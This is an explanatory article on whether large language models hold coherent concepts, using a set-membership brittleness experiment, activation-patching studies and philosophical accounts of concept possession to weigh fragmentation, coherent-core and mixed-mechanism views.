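# Do language models have coherent concepts? Set membership and other tests of conceptual understanding

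## What a concept is, and what it would mean for one to be fragmented

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. These models do well on hard problems but still fail on some very easy ones. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reports a small example. The researchers asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains the character sequence East, and it answered correctly. When they listed the same words as (Hearts, Spades, Clubs), it answered wrongly. Random variation does not explain the difference, because the researchers had the model pick the most probable word at every step.

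Anyone who knows what a set is can see that the two questions have the same answer. The model may have the concept of a set and have made a mistake, or it may have only separate habits that usually lead to the same answer but didn't here. The difference matters to anyone who relies on such a model, because a correct answer is a good guide to the next case only if the model applies the same understanding of the concept in both.

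*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) treats a concept as a set of rules that describe objects. Haiku is a concept because its rules separate haikus from other poems, whereas Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is a single fact that doesn't classify anything. A concept is therefore a reusable rule or category that determines what counts as an instance across many contexts. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to possess a concept, but here a model's concept is coherent if the model applies the same understanding of it in every task that calls for it, even if that understanding is mistaken. It is fragmented if the model handles what should be one concept in several partly independent ways, which can give conflicting answers.

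### What set membership requires

A set is a collection of different things, its elements or members, and nothing about it matters except which things are in it. Two sets with the same members are the same set. So {a, b} and {b, a} name one set, and so does {a, a, b}, where the second a adds nothing. Membership comes down to a chain of comparisons:

x ∈ {z₁, z₂, …, zₙ} exactly when x = z₁ or x = z₂ or … or x = zₙ.

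Reordering or repeating the parts of an "or" statement cannot change whether it is true, so the order and repetition of the listed items cannot affect the answer. Brackets, commas and the language of the question are not part of the rule either, so the answer must stay the same when curly braces become bullet points, or when English becomes a line of Python. Mathematicians often use round brackets for ordered sequences, so (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) is arguably not strictly a set. The answer is still the same, because whether a word occurs in a sequence does not depend on the order.

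The meaning of the elements is also irrelevant. Replacing Hearts with candy, Clubs with belt, Spades with pond and East with actor does not change the answer. The original three are card suits, and Diamonds would complete the group, but neither fact affects membership. Meaning can matter only when someone has to decide whether two expressions, such as "4" and "four", stand for the same element. That problem does not arise when a word either appears in the list letter for letter or is absent.

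Invariance means giving the same answer when only irrelevant features change. Brittleness, its opposite, means failing because of small changes that should not matter. A model with a sound concept of a set should be invariant, but invariance alone proves little, because a program that answered "no" to every question would be invariant without having the concept.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

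A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Within each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

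Attention runs in one direction, so the activations at a word can depend on earlier words but not on later ones. In (Hearts, Clubs, Spades), the activations at Clubs can depend on Hearts but not on Spades, while in (Hearts, Spades, Clubs) they can depend on both. This reordering therefore changes the computation from the second word onward, and nothing in the design forces the two computations to produce the same answer. A model that treats all orders alike must have learned to do so. Likewise, if a question names East only after the list, the activations at the list words cannot depend on which word the question asks about.

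A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps become part of the text, so later tokens can draw on them. It can write that Hearts is not East, that Clubs is not East, and so on down the list, and then use that record to answer.

### Four explanations of a wrong answer

A model may have a coherent but mistaken concept. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. Every haiku this person writes will be wrong in the same way. Similarly, a model might treat a set as containing everything of the same kind as its listed members. It would place Diamonds in (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) however the list was ordered or the question worded, and its definition of a set would contain the same mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues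 represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which returns 1 for a definition or example that is valid under that interpretation and 0 for one that is not. They call the correct interpretation f*. The person's mistaken concept of a haiku is a single f that differs from f*.

A fragmented concept would consist of several such functions, and some irrelevant feature of the question would determine which one applied. For example, a model might compare words letter by letter when the question is in Python code, but judge whether a word fits in with the list when the question is in English. Both procedures would include Hearts in the set of suits and exclude East, but they would give different answers for Diamonds.

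A system can also have a coherent concept and apply it badly. Someone who knows what a set is may still miss a name in a list of three hundred. This is the old distinction between competence, what a system can do in principle, and performance, what it does on a given test. When asked whether East is in a set, a model might compare it with each element correctly, but the result might have too little influence on the next word. In preliminary trials, Hergert and colleagues found more errors with larger sets, which fits this account, although a fragmented concept could produce the same trend. Research on factual knowledge provides better evidence that a model can hold information it doesn't express. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well models rank correct answers internally with how well they express them, using 1,000 generated answers per question. It found that a model can rank the correct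 answer perfectly and almost never produce it.

Finally, the model may have misread the question. If asked whether the set {Hearts, Clubs} contains the character sequence "art", a model might answer "yes" because those letters occur inside "Hearts". It would have correctly answered a question about text instead of the intended one about elements, so its concept of a set could still be faultless.

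The two answers about East count against any mistaken concept that ignores order, which would lead to the same answer for both lists, but they rule out little else. They could come from a slip, a switch between procedures, or a misreading that only one of the two orders triggers. Mancoridis and colleagues distinguish only between understanding that is wrong but internally consistent and understanding that contains conflicting notions of one idea. This division has no separate place for slips and misreadings, though either can make a model contradict itself.

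Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, cannot separate these explanations, because it ignores where the errors fall. Two of the models that Hergert and colleagues tested show how much it can conceal:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong "yes" to a word removed from the set | Wrong "yes" to a word from another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.470% | 1.541% | 0.594% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.462% | 0.073% | 0.076% |

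Each model answered the same 8.7 million questions and got about 46,000 or 47,000 wrong. About 70 per cent of the questions asked about a word that was on the list. Given that proportion, wrongly answering "yes" accounts for roughly two thirds of the smaller model's errors but only about 4 per cent of those made by the larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. In nearly all its errors, Llama-3.3-70B either denied that a listed word was on the list or gave no clear yes or no, which the researchers counted as wrong. If its wrong answer about East was a plain "yes", that was an unusual error for this model. These differences don't explain why either model fails, but they seem to make a single explanation for both less likely than their similar accuracy would suggest.

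An average score also doesn't show how errors cluster. A model that solves 80 per cent of test questions might apply four rules in five without fail, or apply every rule unreliably. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests this in reasoning models with puzzles grouped under 16 concepts, such as "above and below", and ten test queries for each puzzle. The share of puzzles that counted as solved fell steadily as the number of correct answers required rose. The paper takes this as a sign that models often infer a rule but then fail to apply it consistently. That is plausible, though a wrong rule that gives the right answer on some queries would produce a similar decline.

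### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

A concept can be fragmented in a model's behaviour, representations or mechanisms. Behaviour is fragmented when the model gives conflicting answers to questions that are equivalent under the concept. Representations are fragmented when the model encodes one concept in different ways, such as using one code for "is an element of" in English and another for the same relation in Python. Mechanisms are fragmented when the model uses different computations for one task, such as one procedure for lists in braces and another for bullet points.

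In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give an example of a unified representation. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in images, and reaches its highest levels only for that bridge. The pattern also affects what the model writes. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz add that such representations exist alongside cruder rules of thumb in the same model, so finding one does not show that the model always uses it.

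Anyone can observe behaviour from outside. To find out which internal values matter, researchers use activation patching, which copies values from one run of a model into another to see what they cause. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
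3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved value from the Eiffel Tower run, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts, and if it remains "Rome", the relevant information is elsewhere. In one demonstration, copying the layer-20 activation at "Tower" changed the answer to "Paris". But when the same activation was translated directly into words, the closest match was "France", and "Paris" was third. Copying an activation is therefore a better guide to its effect than translating it into words.

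*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying from a successful run into a failed one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from a failed run into a successful one tests whether it is necessary. When either of two attention heads can do a job, restoring one is sufficient, but neither is necessary. Some models also have backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. A patch reveals only what differs between the two prompts, so swapping landmarks will not locate the parts that handle English grammar. For East, one would copy activations from the run on (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) into the run on (Hearts, Spades, Clubs) and look for the point at which the right answer returns. Hergert and colleagues did not look inside their models, so their results are direct evidence only about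 behaviour.

Inconsistent answers do not by themselves show that a model uses different internal mechanisms for different cases. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things in all three trials, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten in all three. They conclude that it used different neural algorithms for different objects. They may be right, but the answers do not establish it. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B could be four times as accurate at naming antonyms with one prompt as with another. They also found attention heads whose output, translated into words, described the task with terms such as "opposite".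 Across their tasks, prompts that gave instructions and prompts that gave examples shared 73 per cent of these heads on average. The heads were less active when the model failed, and patching in stronger activity repaired some of the failures. At least part of the inconsistency therefore came from one shared mechanism working too weakly.

Agreement in behaviour does not prove that the internal representation is unified, either. Kumar and colleagues compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One had evolved on a website where visitors bred images they liked, and the researchers trained the other to copy its output. In the evolved network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and changing a single connection can adjust the mouth while leaving the skull recognisable. In the copy, symmetry appears only at the final layer, and similar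 changes produce meaningless distortions. Both networks are image generators far simpler than a language model, so the comparison shows only that such a difference is possible.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted a language model's internal codes for the same tasks from instructions and from examples, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The codes differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, only four of the 20 most important attention heads for instructions were also among the 20 most important for examples. Yang and colleagues selected their heads by a different criterion, so both results can hold.

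Models can also represent two inputs similarly but process them with different components. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same tasks in text and in images, such as counting objects in a list or in a picture. The representations of text and images became similar only in later layers, and the two versions of a task shared just 18 per cent of their components on average. Yet the components that process the question, or those that generate the answer, could be swapped between the two versions with little loss of performance. The versions therefore used different mechanisms if a mechanism is a particular set of components, but shared much of their mechanism if it is defined by what the components do.

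Researchers disagree about the reverse case, in which networks share one code but seem to use two procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59, as hours wrap around at 12. The networks placed the numbers on circles. Some then appeared to add angles, as on a clock face, scoring each candidate answer c to a + b as cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a fixed step around the circle. Others appeared to average the two points and check which "pizza slice" the midpoint fell in. That multiplies the score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which approaches zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle and the midpoint falls near the centre, so the two procedures should have different weak spots. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole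 groups of neurons together, across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm, so researchers have not agreed on when two computations count as the same, even for addition in a tiny network.

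## Three views of what a model has when it answers correctly

Language models answer most simple questions correctly but get some wrong, and researchers disagree about what these results show. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what it takes to have a concept. On the fragmentation view, a model that contradicts itself lacks the concept, however often it is right. On the coherent-core view, the model may well have the concept, and the test conditions cause its errors. On the mixed-mechanism view, the model has several ways of reaching an answer, only some of which amount to understanding, so it can partly understand a concept.

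### Fragmentation: a concept has to apply generally

The philosopher Gareth Evans set out a well-known version of this requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who thinks that John is happy, and later that Harry is happy, uses the same ability both times, and that ability is the concept of being happy. An ability that worked only for John would not be a concept of happiness. So anyone who can think that a is F must be able to think that b is F, for any b they can think about, and that a is G, for any property G they have a concept of. Philosophers call this the generality constraint. Evans made an exception for combinations that don't make sense. Applied to sets, the constraint means that anyone who can think that Hearts is in a set, and who can think about ponds, can think that a pond is in a set.

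Philosophers disagree about how much generality to demand. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. If only a weaker version holds, a model might have some gaps and still have the concept. Both versions concern the thoughts a person can have, and a person can have a thought and be wrong about it. A child who believes that whales are fish meets the constraint as well as a zoologist does. So a wrong answer about East doesn't violate the constraint unless the model was unable to consider the question.

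Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), made a related observation the basis of an argument about neural networks. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A traveller can memorise one sentence from a phrase book without learning the next, but nobody knows their own language in that way. They called this property systematicity, and argued from it as follows:

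1. Human thought is systematic, and this is not an accident.
2. A system that builds thoughts from reusable symbols is systematic by design, because the same parts in a different arrangement make the other thought.
3. A neural network can handle one of the two thoughts without the other, so its design does not explain systematicity.
4. A network therefore either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a system of symbols.

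*Systematicity redux* explains that in the second case the network is no longer an alternative to a "language of thought", a system of mental symbols with its own grammar. The argument was about theories of the human mind, but its third step also applies to language models, because they have to learn to treat all orders of a list alike.

Trained neural networks are more systematic than their critics expected, but not fully systematic. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reviews experiments in which, for example, a word appears only as a subject in the training sentences and as an object in the test sentences. Standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are almost perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures. In the original tests they failed almost completely at new structures, such as longer chains of phrases than they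 had seen in training. Later work traced part of this failure to quirks in how the answers were written out, and the networks did much better once researchers removed them. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, and it followed new instructions as accurately as people did. Critics then found that it still failed on trivial variations and on more repetitions than its training had included. People are not perfectly systematic either, so it is hard to say whether such a network is systematic enough to pass.

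Fodor later listed five conditions for concepts in a 1998 book. Concepts must act as causes and effects in the mind, apply to things in the world, combine into thoughts and into other concepts, often be learned, and be shared between people. Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), turned several of these conditions into tests and ran them on five image networks. They drew simple pictures in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Three features defined each class: the layout of the shapes, the kind of shape, and whether the edges were clean or fuzzy. A dax was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges.

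The networks did well on three of the four tests. They named about 98 per cent of the pictures correctly when only the relevant features varied. A simple detector trained to find "vertical" in some classes usually found it in classes it had never seen, so the networks encoded that feature in much the same way across classes. Lovering and Pavlick could also erase information about layout and leave shape and edges largely intact. In the fourth test, the system still told apart classes that differ only in layout far more often than chance, even though erasing layout should have prevented this. The networks had encoded the parts of each concept, but their final answers did not seem to depend on those parts. The erasure method may explain this result, because it removed only the most prominent trace of each feature, and better tools have appeared since.

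Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) gives the fragmentation view firmer support, because it concerns the judgements people make and their reasons for them. Peacocke defines a concept by its possession condition, which is what a thinker must do to possess it. To have the concept "and", a thinker must find it compelling to infer "p and q" from p together with q, and to infer each of p and q from "p and q". The thinker must find these inferences compelling because of their form, without needing further argument.

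A condition for membership in a listed set could follow the same pattern. The thinker would have to find the inference from "x is one of the things listed" to "x is in the set", and the reverse inference, compelling because of their form. A model that answers "yes" for Hearts because Hearts goes well with Clubs and Spades would then be right for the wrong reason. A model whose answer changes with the order of the list must also be responding to something other than the form, at least in that case. The condition is demanding because it depends on what causes a judgement, and answers are only indirect evidence of that.

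Hergert and colleagues argue that if a model correctly understood the concept of a set, the order of the elements would not affect its answers. But order does affect them, as do the wording of the question and the meaning of the elements. They conclude that language models lack a "crisp and robust" concept of a set and call the models' understanding "fragmented and convoluted at best".

As it stands, the argument would also deny the concept of a set to a person who understands sets but slips once. It needs a further premise, that the errors are too frequent or too patterned to be slips. The researchers offer two reasons to accept this premise. First, the sets have at most four elements, so the task puts little strain on a model and it is reasonable to expect perfect answers. Second, the questions a model tends to get wrong in English are mostly different from those it gets wrong in Python.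 We would not expect someone with one concept and occasional lapses of attention to find different questions difficult in each format.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. A person who can define a haiku almost certainly understands what one is, so asking for a definition can serve as a keystone, a small set of questions that only someone who understands the concept could answer. Language models often pass this test but then fail to use the concept correctly. This could mean that they have a consistent misunderstanding that no human would have. To check, the researchers asked each model for an example of a concept and then asked it, in a separate query, whether its own output was an example. The models sometimes said no, and the researchers concluded that they contain "conflicting representations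 of the same idea".

The conclusion follows only if a model's output accurately reflects its understanding of the concept. Producing an example and recognising one are different skills, and someone who draws a bad horse can usually see that it is bad. A sonnet has strict metre and rhyme, so a model may have learned the rules but be unable to follow them while writing. That explanation is less convincing when a model fails to produce a pair of words that almost rhyme. Failing the test is therefore better evidence of a fragmented concept when the examples are easy to produce.

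### A coherent core, imperfectly applied

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it, which also depends on memory, attention and chance. A person can lose track of a long sentence and still know the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in a 2020 article on comparisons between people and image-recognition systems. He argued that a machine may behave differently from a person because superficial limits hide its competence. He therefore called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which neither side faces an obstacle that the other doesn't.

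Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend this to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a machine can know anything. Performance can exceed competence, as when a student cheats, or fall short of it, as when a nervous student forgets what she knows. Researchers often warn that a model's good results may not reflect real ability, but they rarely add that bad results may hide it. Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. They argue against it with examples in which the same model succeeded after researchers removed an obstacle.

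A model may answer wrongly because of how it is tested. Hu and Frank tested whether models can distinguish the grammatical "Every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "Every child have studied." They asked the models which sentence was better, and they measured which one the models assigned a higher probability. The two methods gave different results, and the models often looked more competent when measured by probability. Judging a sentence explicitly is a separate skill, and a model can lack it while still following the grammar.

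Comparisons with people can create such obstacles unintentionally. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

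A model may also have too little computation to answer correctly. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers choose before it produces a word. In one question, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions, and "glow sticks" after more. Its training and the question had not changed, so the first answer did not show that it was unable to solve the problem.

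Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. Researchers studying a small network trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around, found that it had a general method for adding while it was still getting new sums wrong. Answers it had memorised earlier interfered with this method, and its results became reliable only after further training removed them.

The set questions contained at least one obstacle of this kind. Hergert and colleagues began every question with an instruction to answer in a single word, which kept the models from checking the list item by item in writing. They also found a few wordings with which all seven models answered all 3,024 questions correctly, a total of 21,168 correct answers per wording, which is far too many for luck. Someone who believes in a coherent core can treat these wordings as the clearest view of what the models know, though a believer in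 fragmentation can reply that a habit tied to one wording would produce the same result.

The effect of order is harder to explain by the conditions of the test. (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) and (Hearts, Spades, Clubs) are equally long, and the one-word answer rule applied to both. A shortage of computation might still tip a borderline case either way, or a competing mechanism might respond to one order and not the other. But without evidence for one of these explanations, defenders of the coherent-core view could excuse any error. To prevent this, Millière and Rathkopf suggest counting a failure as auxiliary when its cause lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. Researchers can find out whether it does only by looking inside the model.

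The coherent-core view also has to show that a wrong answer misapplies the right concept rather than correctly applying a different one. Millière and Buckner discuss the standard example, a nerve cell in a frog that responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the cell represents "fly", its response to a bee is an error, but if it represents "fly or bee", the response is correct. Likewise, a model that places Diamonds in a set containing only the other three suits could be wrong about membership or right about a looser relation, such as "belongs with".

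Many philosophers hold that an internal state's function determines what it represents. The state represents whatever evolution or training selected it to track, and it is mistaken when something else activates it. Researchers can look for such a mistake when a model uses a plural verb after a singular subject. They can check whether the model's activations encode the subject as plural, change them to singular, and see whether the verb changes too. If it does, that is evidence that the model was mistaken about the subject's number, and so that it was tracking grammatical number.

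These arguments show that a model which fails a test may still have a coherent concept. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, offer positive evidence that models have something like one. They gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the matching word, in this case "moon". Each question came after one or more worked examples about other objects. The model gave the exact word 79.5 per cent of the time with one example and 89.5 per cent with 24.

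The researchers then measured how similar the model's internal representations of each pair of objects were, for instance whether the moon's was closer to the sun's than to a spoon's. They made a separate table of these similarities for each set of worked examples and correlated the tables with one another. A table made with 120 examples had a correlation of 0.80 with a table made with one example and 0.97 with a table made with 24. Given a modest amount of context, the relations among the concepts therefore stayed almost the same whichever examples came first. The similarities also had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar two words are, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed code.

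Among dozens of other models, those with tables most like LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This doesn't show that the shared structure causes the better results, because larger and better-trained models might score higher on both measures.

The study makes it hard to argue that text prediction produces only disconnected habits. It is weaker evidence about rules such as set membership. A model deciding whether Diamonds is on a list has to ignore how closely Diamonds resembles Hearts, and representing such resemblances in detail could even contribute to its errors. Conflicts over particular concepts are also possible when the correlation across many concepts is high.

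### Many mechanisms and partial understanding

Besides fragmentation and a coherent core, a third possibility is that a model has both a general method and a collection of shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz defend this position. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels at which a language model can do this.

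At the first level, conceptual understanding, a model links many appearances of one thing to a single internal representation, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with the Golden Gate Bridge. At the second level, the model connects such representations into facts about the world and keeps those facts up to date. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations. When they altered that internal record, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. At the third level, a model replaces memorised cases with a principle that covers all of them. The clearest example is small networks that learn to add by rotating around a circle and then correctly answer sums they have never seen.

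Training rewards correct predictions and puts little limit on how many methods a model can use to make them, so a model tends to acquire several methods for one task and run them side by side. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at around 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and another that its last digit is 5. Together they produce 95. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members differ widely in expertise and mostly work alone. They conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether language models in general understand. It is better to ask which mechanisms produce a particular answer and how much understanding those mechanisms involve.

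This would explain why a model with a sound general method sometimes fails. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough by then. In tests of logical argument, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows an argument's form, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can override it. The model was more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one with absurd premises. For sets, a mechanism that compares words and another that responds to what belongs together might both be active on every question, and the stronger one would determine the model's answer about Diamonds.

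Millière and Rathkopf accept that mechanisms can interfere with one another, but they treat the interference as hiding a competence. Beckmann and Queloz treat the whole mixture of mechanisms as what the model has. The difference affects how far people should trust a model. If a competence is hidden, better test conditions will reveal it. But if the mixture itself produces the answers, we can't tell from a long run of correct answers whether the model used a general method or a collection of shortcuts, and it may rely on shortcuts for the next question.

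One objection is that people also depend on shortcuts, and nobody denies that people understand things. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut and overrule it, and that they look for a few principles to cover many cases. They see little sign of such central control in language models. Their reply depends on how well people do these things in practice. Millière and Rathkopf would also warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method isn't real competence if it differs from the human one. They don't count a table of memorised sums as competence at addition, because it fails on new sums, but they would count a general method, however strange.

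The mixed-mechanism view has its own weakness, which is that almost any pattern of right and wrong answers would fit some mixture. Researchers can test the view only if they can tell the mechanisms apart, and they have made some progress on this. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz cite, separated the parts of a model that contribute to many kinds of input from those that matter only in special cases. When they removed the latter, the model largely lost its ability to recite memorised text and answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived.

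### Four questions that separate the views

Each view leads to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Question | Fragmentation | Coherent core | Mixed mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do irrelevant changes alter the answers in a patterned way? | Yes, with a different pattern for each wording or format | Only where a change makes the task harder | Yes, mainly where a shortcut and the general method disagree |
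| Do definition and use agree? | Often not, even in easy cases | Yes, once both tasks are easy enough | In some tasks and not in others |
| Does one internal mechanism serve many tasks? | No | Yes, even when the model answers wrongly | Partly, alongside special-purpose mechanisms |
| Does understanding require unity? | Yes | Yes, in competence but not in performance | No, though trust may require it |

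The pattern of errors is the evidence for the first question. If a model makes more mistakes on longer lists, and fewer when it can write out its steps, it probably has one method that becomes less reliable when there is more to keep track of. If it accepts Diamonds far more readily than East in every format, a shortcut based on meaning is probably competing with a general method. Errors that fall on one group of questions in English and an unrelated group in Python would favour fragmentation.

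Comparing how a model defines a concept with how it uses it can also reveal a coherent mistake, in which the same error, such as a wrong syllable count for haiku, appears in both. A correct definition followed by incorrect use is harder to interpret, since a model can repeat a definition it has read many times. Defending the coherent-core view then requires identifying what made the use difficult and showing that the model uses the concept correctly when that difficulty is removed.

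Researchers can learn most about internal mechanisms from the questions a model gets wrong. On the coherent-core view, the model should often have worked out internally that East is not on the list before something else changed the answer. On the fragmentation view, the model should often have no such internal result, because the procedure that the question triggered never compared East with the elements. The mixed-mechanism view allows for both, so its supporters need to predict which questions will produce each outcome.

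Experiments alone cannot settle whether understanding requires unity. The fragmentation and coherent-core views largely share unity as a standard but differ on whether language models meet it, whereas the mixed-mechanism view rejects the standard. Evidence about people is relevant to whether the standard is right. If people who plainly know what a set is also rely on several partly independent methods and contradict themselves when the wording changes, then a strict standard of unity would imply that they lack the concept too.

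## Does the answer change when only the wording or the order changes?

We can tell whether a model's mistakes are slips or signs of a fragmented concept by looking at which questions it gets wrong, but the pattern is visible only across many simple questions. Hergert and colleagues asked seven language models almost 61 million such questions.

### How the set-membership experiment worked

The researchers built 22 sets of four elements each:

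- ten complete sets, which exhaust a category, such as the four card suits or the four bases of DNA
- three sets of related words, such as cherry, pear, melon and banana
- three sets of unrelated words, such as candy, amethyst, belt and pond
- three sets of related numbers, such as 100, 200, 300 and 400
- three sets of unrelated numbers, such as 399, 690, 734 and 847

The researchers removed each word of a four-word set in turn and asked every model what was missing. They counted the set as complete only if every model named the missing word each time, for every order of the other three.

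The models were then asked three kinds of question. A positive question asks about a word that is on the list. A negative-member question removes a word from the list and asks whether the remaining three include it. For example, the list might be Hearts, Clubs and Spades, and the question about Diamonds. A negative-intruder question asks about a word from a different set, such as East. Sets of unrelated words had no intruder questions, because a new word would be no more out of place than the words already there.

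Each question appeared with the list in every possible order, which gives 3,024 questions:

1. For a positive question there are 4 words to ask about and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders of the list, so each set yields 96 questions.
2. For a negative-member question there are 4 words to remove and 6 orders of the other three, which makes 24.
3. Intruder questions also number 24 per set, because the list again has three words, with 4 choices of which word to leave out and 6 orders.
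4. The 16 complete and related sets have all three kinds, so they yield 16 × (96 + 24 + 24) = 2,304 questions.
5. The 6 unrelated sets have only the first two kinds, so they yield 6 × (96 + 24) = 720.
6. The total is 2,304 + 720 = 3,024.

The researchers put each question into 2,880 templates. Half of the 960 English templates ask a single short question, and the other half first state what the set consists of, or add it in a separate clause. Each half has 480 templates, which combine two positions for the list (before or after the word in question), two names for it ("set" or "list"), four names for its members ("element", "item", "character sequence" or "string"), two verbs, three styles of quotation mark and five ways of laying out the list. The other 1,920 templates are short Python programs whose output the model has to predict. Half of these use Python's built-in membership test, and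 half go through the list one item at a time.

So each model answered 3,024 × 2,880 = 8,709,120 questions, and the seven together answered 60,963,840. As in the East example, the models always picked the most probable word, and every question included the one-word instruction. A program searched each reply for positive words such as "yes" or "true" and negative words such as "no" or "false". If it found both kinds or neither, as happened in about 0.14 per cent of cases, the answer counted as undecided and therefore wrong.

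### What kinds of mistake the models made

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong "yes" to a removed word | Wrong "yes" to an intruder | Listed word missed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.670% | 5.716% | 4.363% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.470% | 1.541% | 0.594% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 98.512% | 0.019% | 0.000% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.892% | 0.134% | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 98.832% | 0.587% | 0.191% | 1.5% |
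| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.467% | 0.030% | 0.036% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.462% | 0.073% | 0.076% | 0.7% |

The first three columns of figures come from Hergert and colleagues. The last column is not in their paper but follows from the others. It is a model's errors minus its wrong "yes" answers, divided by the number of questions about listed words. It slightly overstates the misses if some undecided answers were to other questions.

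The table implies about 844,000 errors, but the text of the paper gives about 790,000. Leaving out the undecided answers does not explain the gap, since that would give about 759,000. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, made about 55 per cent of the errors, so any statement about the errors as a whole mostly describes that model.

Mistral-24B wrongly said "yes" fewer than 300 times in more than 2.6 million opportunities, but it failed to recognise about one listed word in fifty. A model with a coherent concept would make these errors if it compared words correctly but set its threshold for saying "yes" too high. The same explanation could cover the two 70B models, but not Llama-3.2-3B, which was wrong about equally often on all three kinds of question.

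### Changing the wording

To compare formats, Hergert and colleagues calculated how often a model failed each of the 3,024 questions in each group of templates. This gives one list of 3,024 error rates per group. They then measured the similarity of two lists, a and b, by their cosine:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The value is 1 when two lists have the same pattern of high and low error rates, and 0 when no question causes errors in both. The two Python groups had similar error patterns. English templates that put the list and the question in the same order were also somewhat similar, though less consistently. Otherwise, a model tended to fail different questions in different formats.

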